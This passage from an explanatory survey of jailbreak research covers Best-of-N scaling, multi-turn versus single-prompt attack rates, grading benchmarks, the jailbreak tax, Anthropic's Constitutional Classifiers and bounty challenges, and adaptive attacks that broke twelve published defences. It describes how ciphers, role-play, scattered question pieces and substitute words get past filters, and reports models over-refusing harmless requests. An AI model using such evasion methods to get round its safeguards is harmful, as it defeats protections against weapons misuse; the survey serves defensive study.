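In the mixed set, ten times as many tries always halve the share of requests the model still refuses. That is a power law, although the chance for each single request follows the ordinary formula. More generally, let $f(p)$ describe how the chances are distributed over the requests. If $f(p)$ is close to $c\,p^{b-1}$ for very small $p$, then for large $N$ the share still refused is

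$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; c\int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\,p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; c\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant. In the mixed set, $b$ is about 0.3. A smaller $b$ means that more of the requests are extremely hard, so extra tries help less.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to a slightly different quantity, $-\log(\text{ASR})$, where ASR is the attack success rate. Their equation was $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$. At high success rates, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is almost the same as the share of requests still refused. If the attack has unlocked 90% of the requests, that share is 0.10 and $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is 0.105.

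The researchers also found direct evidence that requests differ in difficulty. They ranked the requests by how many tries each had needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models were strongly correlated, typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

The fitted curve lets a developer estimate from a small test how often a more persistent attacker would succeed. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries on text to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they underestimated it for the weakest models. Without such an estimate, a short test covers only the attempts made, and an attacker could exceed its success rate with more tries and no new ideas.

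Extrapolating much further is risky. Hughes and colleagues suggested that Best-of-N might eventually unlock any request, but 10,000 tries are too few to distinguish a request with a one-in-a-million chance of success per try from one with no chance. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the measured success rates follow a clean power law. It also suggests that their claimed speed-up at very large $N$ comes from the limited size of the test sets. In a set of 159 requests, once there are enough tries to unlock the hardest, no harder ones remain to slow the curve down.

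Best-of-N should also be easy for a company that monitors accounts to notice, because it sends thousands of garbled copies of one request. The researchers turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would too, and left most tests of providers' own classifiers to later work.

### Single prompts and conversations in 2026

Two years after Crescendo, developers and buyers still compared models mainly by their responses to single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), Conley and Chang compared 15 closed models under both single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection.

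They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total, and made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the replies.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
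| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

On single prompts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look about equally safe, but in conversations GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often. All five Claude models in the study had failure rates below 4% for single prompts and between 11% and 17% for conversations. Turning on reasoning for Grok halved its failure rate in conversations, so customers who choose the faster setting without reasoning may not know that it is much less safe.

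All three Amazon models resisted attacks much better in conversations than on single prompts, which complicates the conclusion that conversation makes attacks stronger. This may be because the single prompts and the conversations seem to have covered different kinds of content. If so, part of every model's gap between single-prompt and conversation results comes from the requests rather than the number of turns. The study is good evidence that ranking models on single prompts can't replace testing them in conversations, but weaker evidence of how much the extra turns help an attacker.

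The rates also depend on how Cisco chose and counted the attacks. Conley and Chang deliberately included difficult prompts, so the figures don't estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. Because a conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, the rate isn't the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded.

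Crescendo was the least effective of the five strategies compared, at 20.04% across all models. Role-play, which DAN had used more than three years earlier, was the most effective at 29.89%. Results differed far more between models, with the weakest and strongest at least 79 percentage points apart for every strategy.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models also found that attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as with single prompts. Both closed and open models can evidently refuse a single request reliably and still comply when someone persists. But the 2026 study tested models through their APIs, without the filters that companies add to their products. Chang told the site that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it", though her study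 didn't measure how much they reduce it.

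## How success is measured: benchmarks and graders from 2024

Early attack success rates were hard to compare because researchers used different requests, attempt limits, graders and model versions. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues found in *HarmBench* (2024) that papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different test set-ups by early 2024. The models also changed between tests. AIM, the role-play from Alex Albert's website, worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 in spring 2023, but it worked on none of the 100 requests that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues tried on the January 2024 version in *JailbreakBench* (2024).

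Results can differ even when most of the conditions match. The PAIR paper reports a 48% success rate for its attack on the January 2024 version of GPT-4, while the JailbreakBench paper reports 34% with the same requests, attacker model and limit of 90 queries. On GPT-3.5, the JailbreakBench figure is higher, at 71% compared with 51% in the PAIR paper. Chance and differences in grading could both contribute.

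Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens generated could change the measured success rate by up to 30% when the grader only searched for refusal phrases. If a model agrees at first and refuses three sentences later, a grader given only the first two sentences counts the attack as a success.

### One set of answers, three success rates

Suppose the museum's chatbot must never name a colour, and a tester uses ten different jailbreaks to ask it for the colour of a ripe banana. Three graders then score the replies. The refusal-word check counts every reply without "sorry" or "can't" as a success. The lenient grader counts any attempt to answer, and the strict grader counts only replies that let the tester work out the right colour.

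| Reply | Number of replies | Refusal-word check | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't discuss colours." | 1 | No | No | No |
| A poem about bananas that mentions no colour | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| "Ripe bananas are blue." | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Ripe bananas are yellow." | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Sorry, I can't name it, but lemons have the same one." | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
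| **Success rate** | **10** | **80%** | **50%** | **30%** |

The refusal-word check wrongly counts the poems as successes and misses the hint about lemons. The lenient and strict graders disagree only about the replies about blue bananas. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot obeys its rule should count those replies, but they are useless to someone who needs the colour.

### Three benchmarks

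Three benchmarks released in 2024 fixed some of these conditions so that researchers could compare results. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which include an image. Mazeika and colleagues set the reply length at 512 tokens and trained a version of Llama 2 13B to grade most of the replies. The grader is lenient in that it counts a clear attempt to write malicious code as a success even if the code doesn't work. The researchers chose this rule to separate a model's willingness to help from its ability.

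HarmBench tested 18 attacks on 33 models and found that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Size made no consistent difference within a family of models, whereas larger RLHF models had seemed harder to attack in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. Success rates varied much more between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

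JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The harmless ones can reveal whether a model refuses too much. Llama 2, which looks very safe in many attack studies, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Chao and colleagues also published the jailbreak prompts and the models' replies so that others could check the results.

To choose a grader, they compared six candidates on 300 replies. Three experts had labelled 200 of the replies, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the other 100 were harmless examples. The table shows five of the six graders.

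| Grader | Agreement with the labels | Harmless replies counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase search | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's grader | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Zou and colleagues graded responses by searching for refusal phrases, and Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard. Errors by these two graders may explain part of the disagreement about whether gibberish suffixes transfer between models. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as their grader, partly because anyone can download it and it won't change without notice. With this grader, GCG succeeded on 3% of their requests to Llama 2 and 4% of those to GPT-4, lower rates than earlier papers had reported.

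The third benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how much an answer would help the person asking. Their grader, a language model following written instructions, scores each reply as

$$\text{score} = (1-r) \times \frac{s+c}{2}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ measure how specific and how convincing the reply is. The grader rates both from 1 to 5, and the software converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A fully specific but only half convincing answer scores 0.75, and a cheerful poem with no information scores 0.

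Five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies on the same scale. A refusal-phrase search scored the replies an average of 0.48 higher than the labellers did, almost half the scale. The graders from StrongREJECT and HarmBench each averaged only about 0.01 higher than the labellers.

### Jailbreaks that produced useless answers

Souly and colleagues concluded that researchers had often exaggerated how well their jailbreaks worked. One of their examples was Yong and colleagues' 43% success rate on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent. A published excerpt seemed to show GPT-4 starting to give bomb-making instructions, but the full replies contained nothing usable.

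They then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. On GPT-4o, only two had an average score above 0.5. But when the researchers counted only the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request, the average was at least 0.95 on all three models. Most of these published jailbreaks were therefore weak individually, but the models were very vulnerable to an attacker who could try them all.

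The jailbreaks might have scored badly because the models were still partly refusing, or because the prompts made the models less capable. Souly and colleagues tested the second possibility with Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin. These jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless multiple-choice questions.

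### The "jailbreak tax"

It is hard to check whether a weapon design would work, and dangerous to try. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used system prompts or further training to make Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology, then applied eight kinds of attack and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

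$$\text{tax} = \frac{B-J}{B}$$

$B$ is the accuracy of the original model, and $J$ is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. PAIR reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Many-shot prompts and a simple instruction to ignore the ban had little effect on accuracy, so the refusal training hadn't caused the loss.

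To test a model's own refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite math problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking. Before the test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the problems it was given. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but some attacks reduced its accuracy by as much as 26%. As a control, the researchers used similar problems about unicorns and magic potions, so the strange wording alone can't explain the drop.

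PAIR was among the best attacks by StrongREJECT's measure and the worst by this one. Both results are plausible, because PAIR rewrites the request and can easily change a detail that a calculation depends on, which matters less when someone wants general advice. StrongREJECT's grader also rates how convincing an answer is, so it can give credit to a wrong answer that sounds right.

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Anthropic's more capable models did lose less. They applied 28 jailbreaks, many from experts attacking Anthropic's safeguards, to five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed its longest reasoning.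 The most capable models could read ciphers that Haiku could not. They lost more accuracy on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes, which left out PAIR and TAP, the attacks that reduced accuracy on school mathematics the most in 2025. They also asked each question in ten ways and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. For the attacks they tested, they make a convincing case that developers can't assume jailbroken answers will be too poor to be dangerous. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under one automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, which would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

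### Two outside tests, 2024 and 2026

In May 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute published tests of four widely used models, which it did not name. It used requests from HarmBench and some of its own, and a model and human experts graded the answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that basic attacks produced harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the testers made five attempts. If one success in five was enough, a 40% chance per attempt would give a success rate of 92%. The models were clearly easy to break, but a single attempt may have failed more often than it worked.

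A larger test shows how much the grader still matters. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with HackAgent, a program from his laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. He used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack: TAP, PAIR, one-shot persuasion, and fixed disguises such as codes and role-play templates. He tried all four on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, though PAIR covered only some of the subjects. He added Fable 5.1 later and tested it only with TAP and persuasion.

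A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and five models from different companies then checked them. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of the five judged it harmful. Of the 6,840 replies they checked, 3,217 (47%) met this standard. Franco had previously used three graders, but one of them confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged replies, so its vote gave almost no information.

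The second check changed PAIR's results on Opus 4.8 the most. It confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged replies, leaving 333 jailbreaks in 4,346 attempts. The scoring model must therefore have flagged about 2,150 replies, so the success rate fell from 49% to 7.7%. The scorer's mistakes probably ended many searches too early, as happened when TAP used GPT-3.5 as its evaluator.

For TAP and persuasion combined, Franco also calculated the success rates under stricter and looser rules.

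| Graders who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the safest under every rule, but the order of the other two models depended on the rule. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker model, so its higher rates aren't clear evidence that it was weaker than Fable 5.

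Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP prompts that each model answered, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%, though the two models may have answered different prompts. Franco attributes most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP to the empty replies. That is a reason not to credit the model with better judgment, although an empty reply still gives an attacker nothing.

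Fixed disguises had almost stopped working. They produced 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5, in 46,956 attempts on each model. In a sample Franco read, about a fifth of Fable 5.1's confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then gave the information anyway. A search for refusal phrases could miss these jailbreaks. Franco did not have people check the results on a large scale.

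### Success rates and real harm

A success rate can show that one version of a model is easier to attack than another, if the requests, attacks and grader stay the same, but not how often people will be harmed. Franco argues that with millions of conversations a day, even these rates mean that models regularly produce harmful output. But his rates are for deliberate attacks, and most conversations aren't attacks. He also tested the models without the filters and monitoring companies may add to their products. On the other hand, his graders checked only replies the first scorer flagged, so they couldn't catch any jailbreaks it missed.

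An average also gives an insult the same weight as instructions for a weapon, and it can hide a serious weakness. Fable 5.1's overall rate was 8.19%, but 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation. Some later tests report the resources needed to find a universal jailbreak, and scales for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is appeared in 2026.

Finally, a harmful answer may add little to what the attacker could already find. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the replies would be safe. One of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for ten minutes and found answers to half of 20 random AdvBench requests. The same search found no answers to 20 HarmBench requests that came with specific background material, such as a profile of the person an email was meant to deceive. On average, the attacks in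 HarmBench succeeded considerably more often on requests with such material.

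## Filters around the model and paid attempts to break them, 2025 to early 2026

By the end of 2024, researchers had shown that a patient attacker could get most harmful requests past the safety training of leading models. Anthropic then set a narrower goal. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) accepted that some harmful answers would get out and concentrated on blocking universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

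They reasoned that a novice trying to make such a weapon needs help with a long series of steps. The answers have to be detailed, cover nearly every step and be reliably correct, because the novice can't check them. A trick that works on one question in ten is of little use, but a universal jailbreak effectively gives the novice a model without safeguards.

With this goal, developers could measure a safeguard by how much skilled work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, whereas a single harmful answer is a failure if the goal is a model that always refuses. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM rely on peculiarities of computed attack strings. The new safeguards had a wider scope because they checked whether the conversation was about a forbidden subject, whatever form the attack took.

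### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" in the name is a plain-language list of rules for which content is allowed and which is forbidden. The rules allow explaining school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding a category to the list.

A model without refusal training then writes questions in every category, with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also give a model descriptions of published techniques and have it write new attacks, including long prompts and conversations of several turns. They add ordinary requests from contractors so that the classifiers also learn which requests to let through.

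Two classifiers are trained on this material, one to check the user's prompt and the other to check the model's answer. The input classifier is also trained to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier might miss a coded answer.

The output classifier receives only the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the bookseller's assistant has such a classifier with a threshold of 0.9, and a reader has persuaded the model to write the detective's letter to her sister. The estimate might be 0.1 after the greeting, 0.4 when the letter mentions an arrest, and 0.95 as it starts to name the murderer, at which point the letter breaks off mid-sentence.

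For an answer $t$ of $T$ tokens, with a label $y$ of 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the estimate after $k$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is $-\log p_k$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p_k)$ for a harmless one, so it penalises confident mistakes most. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the classifier good at predicting text. During training, the researchers gradually replaced each $p_k$ with the highest estimate so far, because a single high estimate is enough to stop the answer when the classifier is in use.

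### The bounty programme

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay hackers to report faults. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 per jailbreak for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the cautious, lower end of this range. The estimate relies on participants' self-reported hours.

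For each question, a model listed the key details in an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as many of these details as the average unguarded answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

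One reported attack at first seemed to get every question answered, because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair as a test of the method, but a real attacker would still have received the forbidden text.

Many of the best reports exploited the grader. Participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or asked for such a long answer that it was bound to include some of the listed details. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

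Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answered with a simple model of a process with many steps. Their best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten independent steps is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But an attacker who already knows most of the steps, or can find them elsewhere, needs only the missing ones, so a partial jailbreak may be enough.

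The prototype tested in the bounty resisted attacks, but it was far too strict to release because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website.

### A less strict version

For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also restricted the rules to chemical weapons. Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added.

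Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was too small to be statistically significant, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

The drop from 44% to 0.38% is partly due to the narrower subject. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's rules, which covered all CBRN weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, still far below the prototype's 44%.

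They also tested each layer on a sample of prompts from the bounty. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without refusal training, 14% for one with it, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. On these prompts, most of the reduction came from the input classifier and very little from safety training. Even the unprotected model's rate was low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get past the filter.

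### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a demonstration version of its filtered model. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass each one to reach the next. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had one that Anthropic considered borderline because it needed parts of the answer to the last question. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

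Their methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for sensitive words. Researchers had described all of these by 2023, but the filter had made them much harder to use. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. After passing seven questions, winners needed at least three more hours for the eighth. The often repeated total of 339 participants includes only those who passed the first question, and an unknown number of others failed it.

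On average across the eight questions, the winning answers also contained only about 69% as many of the listed details as an unguarded model's answers. On the second question they contained slightly more. The winners had no reason to improve an answer once it passed, so these figures don't show how much more detail they could have obtained.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, which a novice chemist could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against a new attack.

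### The safeguards around Claude Opus 4

Three months later, Anthropic used the method in a product. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The third level, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as the first model with these protections. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was capable enough to need them.

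Anthropic's policy required safeguards that would "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might read the requirement more strictly. When the policy was written, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic aimed to end that.

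The classifiers were one of several layers of defence. Slower, more powerful classifiers looked for jailbreaks after the event, and outside firms searched forums and black markets for them. A standing bounty programme paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. For 50 hours of work, the top reward comes to $520 an hour, which Anthropic hoped would persuade skilled attackers to report what they found. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some biologists, could apply for access without the filter.

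Before release, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions, and they blocked 99.7%. They also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the bounty prototype. In new red-teaming, testers still found several methods that worked, though most produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all the methods.

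The report also includes a test of how quickly Anthropic could repair the filter. The researchers divided about 16,000 bounty prompts by date, had a model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. The later prompts' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The repair also increased the share of advanced biology questions wrongly blocked in a test set from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same programme, so the test is weaker evidence of how well a repair would work against an attack based on a completely new idea.

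Anthropic expected that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. That could still give an attacker 18 to 36 days of access during a six-month weapons project. The attacker would have to find each new jailbreak in time, use it without being noticed and put up with poorer answers. Anthropic's forecast therefore depends as much on monitoring and quick repairs as on the filter.

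### Reading the question and the answer together

Further attacks exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for the input and the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text and the model puts them together. In output obfuscation, the model answers in substitute words that look harmless to a classifier without access to the question. If the museum's chatbot answers "the same as a canary", an output classifier can't detect that it has named the colour of a banana.

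Some of these disguises made the model much less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy even less.

They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only passes suspicious exchanges on to the second. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

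The final version avoids most of the remaining computation by reusing calculations the chat model has already made. The model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it writes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. In the researchers' example, a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

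Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences. Ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and minimised

$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

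where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A stretch with a score of −4 gets about a three-thousandth of the weight of one with a score of +4. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty, even if the answer later turns harmful. A confident false alarm gets a heavy penalty, as it should, because it would cut off a legitimate answer.

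In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier, and the final score combines the two. Anthropic paid people to attack all four versions. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Attack queries | High-risk attacks found |
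|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The clearest result is the lower computing overhead, which Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The paper also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the later version of the old design had already reached 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that drop.

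The evidence for better resistance is weaker. At the old design's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time.

Four of the 13 attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. Paid participants found no such attack on either of the last two systems. According to a footnote in the paper, however, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

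### Twelve defences retested

Published defences from outside Anthropic did poorly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 12 they tried, most of them more than 90% of the time, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that most developers tested a new defence with old prompts, or with a standard program such as GCG that ignored how the defence worked. Their own attacks adapted to each defence and used a large amount of computing power.

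| Type of defence | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
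| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% for MELON |

When the attacking program knew how MELON worked, its success rate rose to 95%. MetaSecAlign had reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time.

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on every task. This compares one program with the best results of a large crowd, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the program. But a developer who had used only the program would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses, which is a good reason to include people in a test.

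Most of the 12 defences were for prompt injection, and Constitutional Classifiers weren't among them. Three of the four filters were small models, and the attacking program had access to their confidence scores, whereas Anthropic doesn't show users its classifiers' scores. The criticism still applies to Anthropic's 4.4% and 99.7% figures, which come from fixed sets of prompts. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, they are much weaker evidence than the bounty and the public challenge, where people who knew the design could keep changing their approach.

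The two groups also asked different questions. Nasr and colleagues asked whether a defence could be broken at all, and explicitly set aside how hard that was. They wouldn't call a defence secure if someone could break it in a day with a cluster of ordinary processors. Anthropic considers 50 hours of an expert's time a real obstacle because it worries most about novices looking for jailbreaks that others have published. Both positions are reasonable, but the 50-hour obstacle gives little protection if the expert publishes or sells the jailbreak.

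### Cost, detection and bans

Independent tests support the claim that jailbreaks now take more effort to find, at least for some models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for certain kinds of request, AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

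The increase has been very uneven. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differ more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker can choose the weakest model that is capable enough, so one company's filter does less to prevent harm than its test results suggest.

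In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack had beaten Constitutional Classifiers and advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as checking each one.

Defenders can reply that a filter doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful, if attacking it takes time and attracts attention. Participants in the public challenge held more than 300,000 chats, nearly 900 for each person who passed the first question. That many attempts from an ordinary account would give a monitoring system many chances to detect the user, and the company could ban them long before the attack worked. A banned user can open another account, but has to pay for it and risk detection again. The argument is weakest once a jailbreak is finished, because a buyer can skip the hundreds of failed attempts that would have exposed them.

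## What testing before release found and missed, from GPT-5 to GPT-6

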